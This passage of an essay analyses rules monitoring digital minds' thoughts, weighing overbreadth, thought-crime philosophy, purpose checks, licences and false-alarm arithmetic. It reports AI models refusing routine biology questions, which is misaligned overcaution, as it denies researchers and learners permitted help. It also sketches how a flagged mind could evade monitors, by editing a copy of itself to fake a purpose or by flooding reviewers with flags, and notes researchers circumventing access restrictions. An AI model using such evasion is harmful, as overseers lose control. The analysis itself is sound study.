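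The distinction between these two bans, whether making the material harms someone, is also the one that matters for mind crime. If the novelist's tortured prisoner is only a description, there is no victim, and the reasoning in *Free Speech Coalition* protects the novelist. If she has imagined him in enough detail that he suffers, producing the scene harms him, and she loses that protection. It can be hard to establish whether a real child took part in making an image, but investigators know what evidence to look for. Nobody knows what evidence would show that the prisoner suffers, so a court could accept the principle and still be unable to apply it.

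The decision also counts against a weapons clause justified by what a thinker might do next. But a supporter of the clause could reply that a complete, workable procedure for making a nerve agent is much more dangerous than an image that might influence someone.

### Saving a broad law by reading it narrowly

The Supreme Court calls striking down a law "strong medicine" because it also stops the law's good uses. Judges try less drastic remedies first, and *Hansen* shows how far they will go to avoid striking one down.

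Helaman Hansen falsely told immigrants they could become American citizens by having an adult adopt them. More than 450 people joined his programme, and he made nearly $2 million. When one customer's visa was about to expire, Hansen advised him to stay in the country. A jury convicted him under a federal law against encouraging or inducing someone to come to or live in the United States illegally.

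In ordinary English, "encourage" has a broad meaning. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down as overbroad because it thought the law would make it a crime to urge an undocumented immigrant to take shelter in a natural disaster, or to tell her about social services.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. It held that Congress had used "encourage" and "induce" in their criminal-law sense, to mean deliberately soliciting or assisting a particular unlawful act. The law doesn't explicitly require the speaker to intend the act, and Congress removed the words "willfully or knowingly" in 1986. The majority thought those words were unnecessary because the legal terms already include the requirement of intent. It gave the example of "attempt", which ordinarily means "try" but in criminal law requires a substantial step towards the crime. Somebody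 who tells an immigrant to shelter from a hurricane doesn't intend any offence, so on this reading the law doesn't apply to her.

The majority added that even if this weren't the best reading, a court should prefer one that avoids a constitutional problem whenever such a reading is fairly possible. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in dissent, thought the majority's reading departed from the law's text and history and undermined the protection that the overbreadth doctrine is meant to give speech, according to extracts published by LexisNexis (2023). She also called the deterrent effect on speakers "real and pervasive". An aid worker who looks up the law will still find the word "encourages", and may not know that a court has narrowed its meaning.

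Similarly, judges can strike down only the overbroad part of a law and leave the rest in force, as the Supreme Court did with a Washington statute in *Brockett v. Spokane Arcades* (1985). They can also leave the whole law in force and reverse one person's conviction. *Broadrick* cites the case of Jesse Cantwell, a Jehovah's Witness who played a record attacking the Catholic Church to two Catholic men on the street in New Haven. A Connecticut court convicted him of breaching the peace. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction but left the offence in place, because the state still needed it for people who did threaten public order.

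Courts could still apply some of these remedies to a predicate. If a court found the ranking clause overbroad, engineers could delete it and keep the weapons and cruelty clauses. A court could also order the authority to ignore a flag against one historian, as the Supreme Court reversed Cantwell's conviction, but she would first have to disclose her trace.

A court couldn't narrow the predicate by interpreting it. A judge might rule that the weapons clause implicitly requires an intention to build the weapon or help someone else build it. With a human law, that ruling would be enough to free the historian. The predicate would still flag her, because it doesn't test for intention and a judge's interpretation doesn't change it. Someone would have to write a new predicate that detects the intention. If nobody can, the judge must either leave the clause too broad or strike it down.

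A predicate would at least meet Jackson's objection, because the calculation would define everything it forbade, and no unpublished understanding among lawyers would make the real rule narrower than the written one. But if the calculation is a neural network that nobody can interpret, the historian will know no more about what is forbidden than the aid worker does.

### What happens when every violation counts

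Hansen couldn't point to a single prosecution for protected speech in the 70 years since Congress passed the immediate predecessor of the law he broke. The majority took this as evidence that the law was narrow. But the Ninth Circuit thought the law's ordinary meaning covered remarks that people probably make countless times a day. Even if it did, prosecutors may have had no interest in charging anybody for giving advice about a hurricane.

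Broad human laws are bearable partly because they aren't fully enforced. Police don't see most violations, prosecutors don't pursue most of those the police do see, and juries can refuse to convict. Police, prosecutors and jurors can each notice that a case is absurd. Legislators know this, so they can use a broad word like "encourage" without expecting the state to punish everything it covers.

A predicate, or exact test, would flag every violation. If a legislature translated an ordinary criminal law word for word into such a test, the test could therefore burden far more people than the original law did, even if the translation had no errors. The legislature would also learn less from people who break the rule. When thousands of people quietly ignore a bad law and nothing terrible happens, that is evidence against the law, and the legislature would lose this evidence if every violation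 were flagged.

The best reply is that discretion protects people unequally, as when the park keeper lets in a relative's car. A predicate would treat two minds who followed the same reasoning alike, but under discretion, a respected chemistry professor might never hear that she was flagged, while an unemployed mind might lose access to her hardware.

The U.S. Supreme Court notes in *Broadrick* that it has allowed overbreadth challenges to laws that required people to get official approval to express themselves and gave local officials no standards for granting it. In the same case, the Court upheld an Oklahoma law partly because the law didn't single out particular groups or viewpoints.

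A predicate would still leave some unfairness. It would treat the historian and the weapon-maker equally only in that neither gets any consideration. The drafters' choice of test also determines which professions it will trouble. And once an innocent mind has been flagged, an official still has to decide whether to believe her explanation, and prejudice can affect that decision.

Supporters of the rule could keep the predicate for detecting violations and let officials decide which flagged cases to pursue. Officials could then show mercy again, but also favouritism. The innocent mind would still lack a compliance proof, so she could lose a job even if every official agreed to drop the case.

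### Why the law doesn't punish thoughts

So far the objection has been that a rule on thought would catch the wrong people. Under an older principle, the state must not punish anyone merely for thinking, even if the thought is wicked. Mendlow examines the usual reasons for this principle and finds that none works in every case.

The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen wrote that if the law punished every improper thought, "all mankind would be criminals". Mendlow answers that life would be just as intolerable if the law punished every unkind act, yet nobody concludes that all acts should go unpunished. A state could punish only the rare thought that is dangerous, wicked and provable. This answer works less well for a predicate than for a human court, because it depends on picking out the grave cases, and the weapons clause can't do that.

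Mendlow challenges another common reason for not punishing thoughts, that they are harmless. He focuses on intentions, which are different from fantasies and wishes. Someone who intends to kill has committed himself to looking for an opportunity and taking it, and people tend to stick to their decisions. If he is competent and has the means, his intention may be as dangerous as reckless driving, which the law punishes. Mendlow thinks the intention also wrongs the intended victim, who could reasonably demand an apology.

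Courts already judge states of mind, though people say that nobody can prove what another person is thinking. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that no court can "search the heart". In one federal carjacking case, prosecutors used an accomplice's account of the plan to prove that a man had been willing to kill if necessary. Mendlow accepts that intentions are usually difficult to prove, and that trying to prove them invites intrusive policing. The difficulty of proof might largely disappear for digital minds with traces. A society that had spared thoughts only because it couldn't prove them would then lose its reason for doing so.

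The philosopher R.A. Duff offers a more principled reason. He argues that until someone begins to commit a crime, we should treat him as a person who can still change his mind, and therefore reason with him instead of punishing him. Mendlow finds this naive when there is overwhelming evidence that the person won't change his mind. Duff's argument also assumes that forming the intention isn't already a serious enough wrong to punish, which is the point in dispute.

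Mendlow's own argument has two premises:

1. The state may punish a kind of wrongdoing only if it may, in principle, use force to stop it simply because it is wrong.
2. The state may never use force to stop a thought simply because the thought is wrong.

It follows that the state may not punish thoughts. He calls the first premise the Enforceability Constraint, under which the state may punish an act only if it may in principle use force to stop it. If the state may punish you for making a bomb, the police may also march you out of your laboratory. Suppose a man makes illegal drugs in a treehouse, and the police can stop him only by cutting down the tree and paralysing him. They mustn't do that, but only because it would injure him so badly, not because he has a right to make drugs. Force is therefore still permissible in principle, and the state may punish him.

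The second premise rests on what Mendlow calls a right of mental integrity, a right against direct and forcible manipulation of one's mind. He imagines a device that detects a wicked intention and removes it without any other damage. The state would still wrong the person by using it. Mendlow suggests this is because our thoughts make us who we are far more than our actions do.

He doesn't claim to have fully justified either premise, and argues mainly that American law already assumes both. The second is easier to doubt. Someone who thinks no one has a right to keep a firm intention to murder will see nothing wrong with the device, as long as it never makes a mistake.

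### Applying the argument to digital minds

An authority that halts or reroutes a digital mind would be doing something very like using Mendlow's device. On his view, it couldn't justify this by saying that the thought was wrong. Punishing the mind afterwards instead would be the indirect mind control that his argument condemns. His argument might not cover withholding a compliance proof, because he allows that some penalties may be too light for it to apply. But losing the proof is not a light penalty for a mind that needs it to keep her job or her hardware.

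The right of mental integrity isn't absolute. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the Supreme Court let a state medicate a seriously mentally ill prisoner against his will if it established that he was dangerous and that the treatment was in his medical interest. Mendlow thinks the police may use a stun grenade on a terrorist who is about to set off a bomb. This disrupts his intention, but the police do it to save lives, not because the intention is wicked. Mendlow sees no barrier in principle to detaining people for their thoughts on similar grounds, but the state would have to show that nothing less intrusive would protect the public, and he doubts it ever could.

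For weapon design, there are usually less intrusive measures than restricting thought. The authority could check what a mind sends out, or control the factories and materials. The argument that restricting thought is necessary would be much stronger if those measures failed and the design could be built overnight.

Mendlow's argument gives a torturer of simulated people little protection. A right to control who you are doesn't include a right to control somebody else's pain. If a simulated person is a real victim, hurting him is better described as an act inside a mind than as a thought, and the state may stop it as it would stop an assault. Applying this to digital minds would still require a line between thinking and acting, and in a computer both are steps of a computation.

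But the authority would be acting on a flag, without knowing for certain that there was a victim. In *Harper* the state had to establish the danger before it interfered with the prisoner's mind. In the worked example, where violations are rare, 99 flags in 100 are false. Such a flag might justify asking the novelist a question, but it doesn't establish that anyone needs rescuing. If cruelty to simulated people turned out to be common, most flags could be correct, and the authority would have a much better case for stepping in at once.

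## Can exceptions for historians, novelists and ethicists be written into the rule?

A formal rule has only the exceptions its drafters write into it, whereas a judge can read new ones into a law. The drafters could define a legitimate purpose exactly, license the people whose work needs an exception, or have someone review each flagged episode. Violators will claim any exception they can, so the drafters would also need a way to check who qualifies.

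### Purpose as part of a plan

The historian's purpose in working out how to make the nerve agent was to explain the past. Before a computer could check that, somebody would have to define what it means to act for a purpose. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) define an action as being for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose as fully as possible. They had hospitals in mind, where American privacy law lets staff use a patient's records for treatment but not for gossip.

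They model planning as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads to each next state. A reward, r, measures how much an action serves the purpose. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A plan picks one action for each state, and its score is the expected value of

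r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. A plan is for the purpose if no other plan scores higher and it has no unnecessary actions.

Their example is a physician who takes an X-ray and may send it to a private practice that he owns. The X-ray has a 90% chance of being clear enough for him to make a diagnosis at once. Otherwise he has to send it to the practice, whose test succeeds 80% of the time. The only reward is 12 for a diagnosis. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, sending only the unclear X-rays scores about 10.5. Sending all of them scores about 9.5, because it delays most diagnoses for no reason. The auditor can therefore conclude that a physician who sends a clear X-ray is not doing it for treatment.

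Tschantz and colleagues used an online survey to check whether people understand "purpose" in this way. Participants read about a case worker who shares a patient's record with a specialist, under a policy that allows this only for treatment. The case worker's sole goal was either to treat the patient or to save the hospital money, and the specialist either succeeded or failed. This is how many of the 187 participants said the case worker had obeyed the policy:

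| Case worker's goal | Specialist succeeded | Specialist failed |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the patient | 97% | 95% |
| Saving money | 24% | 17% |

The goal mattered far more than the result, as the definition predicts. The definition also gives a sensible result for the novelist's failed drafts, since each was an attempt at a good scene. But participants learned the case worker's goal from the survey itself, whereas an auditor has to find it out. Tschantz and colleagues also acknowledge that mentioning plans may have prompted participants to think about them.

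### One thought can fit several plans

If an X-ray is unclear, a physician who cares about his patient will send it to his own practice, and so will a physician who only wants the fee. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability". An auditor can prove a violation only if no plan for treatment includes what the physician did, and the researchers consider it practically impossible to prove that he obeyed the rule.

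This doesn't trouble them much, because a greedy physician who behaves exactly like a good one still does the right thing for his patient. But a weapon-maker who behaves exactly like a historian still ends up with a procedure for making a nerve agent.

When the same chemistry could serve either study or weapon-making, the wording of the exception decides who benefits from the ambiguity. If a mind may work out the procedure only for study, the rule catches only thinking that fits no plan for study, so it misses the weapon-maker, whose chemistry fits such a plan. If the rule instead forbids working out the procedure to make a weapon, it can clear only thinking that fits no plan for making one. The historian's chemistry fits such a plan, so the rule can't clear her.

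Biologists face the same ambiguity. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom.

The ethicist also fits the model badly because somebody has to set the rewards, and it isn't clear how many points she should earn for imagining humiliation after fear. She may not know what she is looking for until she finds it. Tschantz and colleagues admit that their model sets an unrealistically high standard, because people don't plan perfectly. A test that requires the best possible plan would count many of her digressions as unnecessary, and therefore as not done for ethics.

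For the novelist, the rule should test whether her prisoner suffers, not why she is writing. An exception for fiction would let a torturer go on hurting simulated people as long as he wrote about it afterwards.

### Searching the trace for the real plan

A hospital's auditor sees what the physician did but not how he decided to do it. A digital mind's trace also records how it decided, so a predicate might be applied to the mind's actual plan instead of to the plans its behaviour could fit. The trace may show that, a week before the flagged episode, the historian decided to leave the chemistry out of her book. In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing extend their definition from actions to the use of information, which is closer to what a mind does when it thinks.

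Nobody knows how to find a plan among the billions of numbers in an emulated brain. The plan may also be vague or mixed with others, as when a historian wants both to explain the past and to embarrass a rival.

The predicate could search the previous week whenever it flags an episode. In the example of a billion digital persons, each with 1,000 episodes a day, it would read another 7,000 episodes per flag, or about 71 billion a day across the society. That is only 7% more than the trillion episodes it already reads. Searching the previous year would add about 3.7 trillion. The extra work would also fall on a few people. If the predicate flagged a historian once a day, her proofs would have to cover about 8,000 episodes a day instead of 1,000, unless she could reuse earlier ones.

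Checking a plan can take much longer than reading it. Tschantz and colleagues' program, running on a laptop, took up to 27 seconds per audit with a model of 1,088 states and up to 70 minutes with one of 16,250. A model of a historian's possible next thoughts would have to be far larger.

If the proof succeeded, the authority would still not see her plans. If it failed, she would have to disclose a week of her life to explain herself, rather than a minute. She would also have a reason to keep telling herself what she was doing and why, in whatever form would pass the test, and few people work well while doing that.

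To claim the historian's exception, a violator's trace would have to show a plan to write a history. Faking that plan is hard, because the trace would also record the decision to fake it. But he could make a copy of himself and edit it so that it sincerely wanted to write a history. The copy would pass an honest test of purpose, and he could collect its notes when it had finished.

To stop him, the authority would have to include copying and editing in the trace and control what the copy sent out. It could also test whether the project is real. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) requires checking that the claimed purpose can be achieved and that the user is allowed to act for it. A supposed historian with no documents would fail the first check.

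### A licence that hides its holder

A trace can show that someone believes she is a judge, but not that anyone appointed her. A licensing board could supply that fact by checking who she is and signing a digital licence that states she qualifies. Because a computer can check a signature quickly, she can prove in zero knowledge that she holds a valid licence without showing which one.

She could also build the licence into her compliance proof. The public statement would become "either T returns 0 on my trace, or I hold a valid licence". The authority would learn that at least one of these is true but not which, so using the licence wouldn't reveal that she thinks about torture or nerve agents. The board would still know who she is, because it had to vet her.

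The closest existing arrangements are programmes in which AI companies give vetted customers access to abilities they withhold from the public. These programmes depend on customers identifying themselves, and they regulate only the use of a tool, which is much narrower than regulating thought. They do show who tends to get access when an organisation is worried about catastrophic misuse.

### Whom the AI companies admit

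When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, it deliberately diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In August 2026 it reported an update that reduced these diversions by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remains unusable for professional biology research. Biologists can apply to a separate verification programme for fewer restrictions.

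OpenAI's main biology programme admits only organisations. According to *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove their identity and affiliation, and their research must fit their institution's mission. They must also promise controls against misuse by their own staff and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can end their access whenever it thinks this necessary. The approved uses range from vaccine development to regulatory work. None covers a novelist's or a historian's work, though an ethicist might qualify under "responsible-research activities".

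OpenAI also has a model for the life sciences, GPT-Rosalind. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported at its launch that OpenAI would reserve it for organisations that do legitimate research and have strong security. It became available to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic likewise offers *Claude Mythos 5.2*, its most capable model for computer security and life sciences research, only to vetted organisations.

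Individuals have a better chance in computer security. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, has three tiers, and independent researchers can apply for one, Defense Access. Applicants describe their work and their security controls, and Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days. Anthropic and the US government jointly review organisations for the Specialized tier. Anthropic may reject an organisation because of what it does, whom it works for or its legal environment, or because its identity can't be confirmed.

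A licence may give access to only some restricted material. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers but still blocks anything associated with weaponisation. *BioTIER* (2026) proposes that AI models withhold the most dangerous biological content from almost everyone, limit some of the rest to verified scientists under institutional oversight, and share harmless content with anyone. By the same standard, a complete, working procedure for making a nerve agent would probably be off limits even to a licensed historian.

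### What applicants complain about

Some researchers object to being blocked at all. A post on bede.im, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), describes asking six models about a laboratory technique for testing patients' samples for microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and so did four models that anyone can download. An expert colleague rated the best two answers from those four above Opus 5's. This was only one question, but if the result is typical, the block inconvenienced an honest researcher without keeping the information from anyone else.

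OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers". James Diggans of the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience calls restrictions on biology questions frustrating but thinks they are right, according to Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, a Bulgarian summary of a TIME article.

Experiences of the approval process vary. AppSec Santa (2026), a computer security newsletter, reports that Anthropic's system blocked a researcher in the morning and the company approved the same researcher three hours later. It suggests that approval depends on having public work tied to a particular organisation.

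Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, reports that an AI company gave her research team 25 places on a plan for scientists, but her university's policy required approval even for free AI tools. She asked for approval, received an automated ticket, and still had no decision 18 days later. She calls having access without permission to use it an "authorisation gap". A licensed digital mind might face a similar gap if her employer or the owner of her hardware had its own rules. If she ran a thousand times faster than a human, she would experience an 18-day wait as about 49 years.

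### Amateurs, dissidents and beginners

Lavinda also examined ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing, most of which don't deal specifically with dangerous subjects. Half admitted only certain types of institution. This makes screening easy, but a retired chemist who studies wartime laboratories at home has no institution, and neither do most novelists. A first-time novelist also has no earlier novel to cite.

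Beginners face a further difficulty because they have to think about a subject before they can become experts in it. In July 2026, users complained that Fable 5 wouldn't explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). Those users could look it up in a textbook, but a digital mind that needed a licence to think about nerve agents couldn't learn enough chemistry on her own to earn it.

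A supervised trainee might fare better, though the self-taught would still be left out. OpenAI's approved uses include scientific education under an institution's supervision. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a plan open to heads of research groups at academic and nonprofit institutions, who can then add members of their laboratories.

Dissidents may have the most to fear, because hiding one's identity looks suspicious. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* relays a New York Times report about researchers who got round Anthropic's geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work. Anthropic cut them off without knowing whether they were trying to develop a weapon. That may well have been sensible, given what was at stake and that losing access to Claude harmed the researchers much less than losing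 the ability to think would have. But a dissident hiding from a hostile government might get round the same restrictions and obscure the purpose of their work for innocent reasons.

According to Vesti.bg, the campaigner Connor Leahy argues that governments, not companies, should make decisions about dangerous AI. This is attractive for tools because voters can at least remove a government. If governments also licensed thoughts, a historian investigating a government's weapons programme would need that government's permission to think about it, and an ethicist who concluded that licensing was unjust could lose her licence.

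A weapon-maker could lie to the board, steal or borrow a licence, or qualify honestly and change his mind later. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends checking researchers' credentials, binding them to approved projects and monitoring them continuously to limit misuse of sensitive biological data. Customers in Anthropic's security programme must normally let the company keep their data and have people review automated flags. Under both arrangements, people give up some privacy to get more access. For a digital mind, continuous monitoring would mean letting somebody read her thoughts.

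An anonymous licence protects its holder's privacy, but it also stops the authority from noticing that one holder works on nerve agents every day. It would help if the licence produced only a limited number of single-use codes each month. The authority would see any code used twice but couldn't connect the others to their owner. Secure hardware could make the licence harder to lend, but it would also have to deal with copies. A mind that can duplicate herself could duplicate her licence too, and one of the copies might later decide to build a weapon.

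A licence for novelists would not protect a prisoner whom a novelist imagines, if that prisoner can suffer. Torturers would gain the most from such a licence, so they would have a strong reason to publish a few novels to qualify for it.

### A second look at each flag

A reviewer can use facts that appear in neither the trace nor a licence. She could check whether the historian's procedure is already in every university library, ask the publisher about the book, and accept an amateur no licensing board would recognise.

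In the worked example, the predicate flags 99,000 violations and 10 million innocent episodes a day. Suppose reviewers uphold 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones. They then uphold 94,050 correct flags and 100,000 false ones, so about half of the upheld flags are correct, compared with 1% before review. But reviewers have to open 10 million innocent episodes a day to do this, and they dismiss 4,950 real violations, in addition to the 1,000 that the predicate missed.

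If the second classifier from the same example, which is right about 99% of the flags it checks, goes first, reviewers open far fewer episodes:

| Procedure | Violations still flagged per day | Innocent episodes still flagged per day | Share of flags that are correct | Innocent episodes opened per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate alone | 99,000 | 10 million | 1% | 0 |
| Review of every flag | 94,050 | 100,000 | 48% | 10 million |
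| Second classifier, then review | 93,100 | 1,000 | 99% | 100,000 |

The last row assumes that the classifier and the reviewers make unrelated mistakes.

Even a 1% error rate is a serious problem for someone whom the predicate flags every day. If the reviewers' mistakes are random, they will wrongly uphold three or four of her flags a year on average, and she has a 97% chance of at least one in any given year. A mind flagged only three or four times a year would have a flag wrongly upheld about once in 27 years. An authority could reasonably review flags more carefully for people with a long record of innocent ones, but it would have to keep that record.

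There is little evidence on whether reviewers could reach these error rates. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes an automated check on research plans that refused none of 288 legitimate ones, which is consistent with a true refusal rate of up to about 1%. But 280 of the plans differed only in the name of a gene, so the test shows that the check can recognise one kind of legitimate plan very reliably. Historians' reasons would vary much more.

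*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 61 routine biology tasks and 46 that resembled real research but concealed a hazard. Most refusals came from filters that acted before the model started to reason. Models that had room to reason showed potential to identify more of the real threats. This is a modest reason to follow a quick formal check with a slower reviewer, as long as the reviewer is free to disagree with the check.

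The review would suit the historian best, because a person could check much of the ordinary evidence that would clear her. The ethicist's result would depend more on who reviewed her. A reviewer could read her paper and see that the list of agonies was for a hospital, but might be less fair to an ethicist who had sincerely concluded that torture is sometimes right. The novelist's reviewer would have to decide whether the prisoner was suffering, and she couldn't tell by watching the scene.

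A violator would bring a cover story to the review. Checking it against the earlier trace would expose many lies. If two reviewers had to agree before clearing a weapons flag, charming or bribing one of them would not be enough. He might also set off thousands of harmless flags, or persuade others to, so that tired reviewers stopped looking closely. The authority could hold back any output until the review was over, so that he gained nothing by wearing them down.

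It could also mix episodes with known answers into the reviewers' work to check whether they were still paying attention. Chemists could prepare these test cases for weapons, but preparing them for cruelty would first require knowing which simulated prisoners had really suffered.

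## What do narrower rules let through, and when is the trade worth it?

Exceptions help only people who can get a licence or convince a reviewer. A legislature could also forbid less, so that fewer innocent minds needed an exception. But a narrower rule misses more violations, and the legislature would have to decide how many false alarms to accept to stop one more violation.

### Five rules, from broad to narrow

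| Rule | What it flags | Whom it frees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject rule | Any thought about a forbidden subject, such as nerve agents or torture | Only people who never think about the subject | A careless forecaster who makes simulated people miserable while thinking about something else |
| Detail rule | Working out a weapon or an act of cruelty in detail | Newspaper readers, and most people with passing unwanted thoughts | A plotter who decides on an attack and leaves the details to somebody else |
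| Plan rule | Detailed working-out joined to a plan to act on it | The historian, the novelist and the ethicist | A mind that designs a weapon out of curiosity and later decides to use it; cruelty that stays inside the computation |
| Victim rule | Creating a being that can suffer | Everyone who only thinks about harm | All weapon design; suffering that the test doesn't recognise |
| Outward-act rule | Only what a mind does outside its own computation | Every thinker | All mind crime; weapon designs that haven't left the mind |

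The weapons and cruelty clauses are detail rules, so they flag the historian, whose reconstruction is worth reading because of its detail. The plan rule would not flag her, and there is a principled reason to draw the line at plans. Mendlow quotes Duff's distinction between thoughts that can be complete in themselves, such as fantasies, and thoughts that fail unless the thinker acts, such as intentions. The novelist's scene is complete once she has imagined it, whereas a poisoner who never poisons anyone has failed to do what he intended.

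Some philosophers would free the poisoner too, as long as he has only made plans. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue that an intending criminal isn't culpable until she unleashes a risk that she no longer fully controls. Mendlow replies that someone who steals nuclear launch codes also keeps control of the risk, yet everyone else still has reason to object. *Think Again* (Wallace-Wolf 2021) instead defends the planner by arguing that people have a fundamental moral interest in thinking, which includes believing and intending whatever seems warranted to them, even when it isn't. On this view, an odious intention deserves protection because it is part of thinking, not only because courts might misjudge it.

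The victim rule applies to any thought that has a victim, whatever its type, so it can cover the careless forecaster, whom all the broader rules might miss. It would allow the novelist's work unless her prisoner could suffer. But a digital person who copies herself, or brings up a new mind as her child, also creates a being that can suffer. Bostrom and Shulman hold that society must regulate AI reproduction to prevent the creation of minds whose lives wouldn't be good enough. The authority could therefore let people openly create beings that can suffer, with protection for them, and forbid only creating them in secret. It would then need another rule against hurting them afterwards.

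The outward-act rule would let through all mind crime, but it is the closest to ordinary criminal law, and nobody would have to prove anything about her thoughts. Mendlow (2020), in *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes*, argues that punishment should always target the criminal action, never the offender's state of mind as a separate wrong.

Whichever narrow rule a legislature chose, some violators would reshape what they did to fit it.

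### When a flag is worth it

To choose between these rules, the legislature needs a way to weigh a missed violation against a false alarm. Let p be the probability that an episode is a violation, given everything that the predicate can detect. Let V be the harm that a flag prevents if the episode really is a violation, and F the harm that it does if the episode is innocent. On average, flagging the episode prevents p × V of harm and causes (1 − p) × F. It does more good than harm if

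p × V > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently V / F > (1 − p) / p

If p is 1%, for example, stopping a violation has to be worth more than 99 false alarms.

The base rate, b, comes in because p depends on it. Let L be the number of times more common the evidence is in violations than in legitimate episodes. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives p / (1 − p) = L × b / (1 − b). The flagging rule then becomes

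L > (F / V) × (1 − b) / b

Suppose that one episode in 10 million is a violation, and that stopping a violation is worth 1,000 false alarms. Flagging an episode then requires evidence at least 10,000 times more common in violations than in legitimate thought. A complete procedure for making a nerve agent might meet that standard in the general population. Among historians of chemical warfare, such procedures are much more common in legitimate thought, so finding one is much weaker evidence of a violation.

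V is the harm the flag prevents, which can be far smaller than the harm the violation does. A flag that comes after a simulated prisoner has suffered can only prevent the next episode. Flagging a weapon design prevents an attack only if the designer would otherwise have gone ahead and nobody would have stopped him later.

### 254 false alarms for one more violation

The broad predicate in the example of a billion digital persons catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags one legitimate episode in 100,000. Suppose engineers offer the legislature a narrower predicate that catches 60% of violations but wrongly flags one legitimate episode in 10 million.

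| | Broad predicate | Narrow predicate |
|---|---|---|
| Violations stopped per day | 99,000 | 60,000 |
| Violations missed per day | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| False alarms per day | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1% | 37.5% |
| Average false alarms for an innocent person | Three or four a year | One in 27 years |

The broad predicate stops 39,000 more violations a day and causes 9.9 million more false alarms, or about 254 extra false alarms for each extra violation stopped. It is therefore worth having only if a violation is more than about 254 times as bad as a false alarm.

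The broad predicate looks better when compared with having no rule, as its supporters might do, than when compared with the narrow predicate. It causes about 101 false alarms for each violation it stops, so it beats having no rule if a violation is more than about 101 times as bad as a false alarm. The narrow predicate causes only 1.7 false alarms for each violation it stops. If a violation is 150 times as bad as a false alarm, the broad predicate is better than no rule but worse than the narrow one.

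Whether preventing one violation justifies 254 false alarms depends on what a false alarm involves. An episode in this example lasts about a minute, so a violation might be one minute of torture. If each false alarm takes a minute of an innocent person's time, the total is a little over four hours, and many people would think preventing the torture well worth that. If each takes a day, the total is more than eight months, and the answer is less obvious. If each forces a survivor of abuse to show her memory of it to a stranger, 254 of them seem clearly worse than one minute of torture.

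The base rate matters just as much. If violations were ten times as common, the broad predicate would raise about 25 extra false alarms for each extra violation it stopped. At one violation in 10,000 episodes, it would raise about a quarter of a false alarm for each, and would be worth having even if false alarms were fairly serious. At one in 100 million, it would raise about 2,540. So if careless cruelty to simulated people turned out to be common, and weapon design very rare, the same legislature could sensibly choose a broad cruelty clause and a narrow weapons clause, though it would have to choose before anyone had measured either base rate.

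### The argument from stakes

The strongest case for a broad rule is that one missed computation could contain a vast number of victims. Yudkowsky imagines trillions of people suffering and dying inside a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that never outwardly kills anyone. According to an entry on the online forum LessWrong, the victims could outnumber real people, because an AI predicting seven billion people might model many possibilities for each one. The result could be orders of magnitude worse than all human tragedies to date. Repeating a computation might add to the harm, since Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience.

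A few such cases would change the calculation. Suppose that one violation in a million has a billion victims and every other violation has one. The average is then about 1,001 victims per violation, almost entirely because of the rare enormous cases. If a minute of torture for one victim is at least as bad as one false alarm, the average violation is more than 254 times as bad as a false alarm, and the broad predicate appears to be worth having.

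The comparison should use the number of victims in the extra 39,000 violations that the broad predicate stops and the narrow one misses, not the average. If the narrow predicate already catches the cases with enormous numbers of victims, the extra violations may have only one victim each.

A modest check could plausibly find a billion simulated people. Simulating them in full, at human speed, would need about as much computing as the whole society in the example, and somebody would notice the electricity use. Outsiders may never learn of one tortured prisoner, but they are much less likely to miss a billion.

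This reply has limits. A victim might need much less computing than a full human mind. According to LessWrong's entry, a model could leave parts of a mind abstract and still do enough of the computation to be conscious. Some minds may also have enormous amounts of hardware. Sotala and Gloor cite a published estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. A superintelligence with that much computing could hide a billion victims in a tiny fraction of it.

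The legislature could therefore make the rule depend on how much computing power a mind has. A novelist with barely enough to run herself would have to pass only the narrow predicate, while a mind with a million times as much would have to pass the broad one. This would apply the broad predicate to the minds that could create vast numbers of victims, which are the ones the argument from stakes is about, and spare most others. It would be unfair to a harmless historian who owned a data centre, but she could avoid the broad predicate by giving up computing power she didn't need.

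### Do larger numbers favour a broad rule?

One objection to the argument from stakes is that a larger population also has more innocent minds. If the population in the example grows from a billion to a trillion and nothing else changes, the broad predicate stops 39 million more violations a day than the narrow one and causes 9.9 billion more false alarms. That is still 254 more false alarms for each additional violation stopped.

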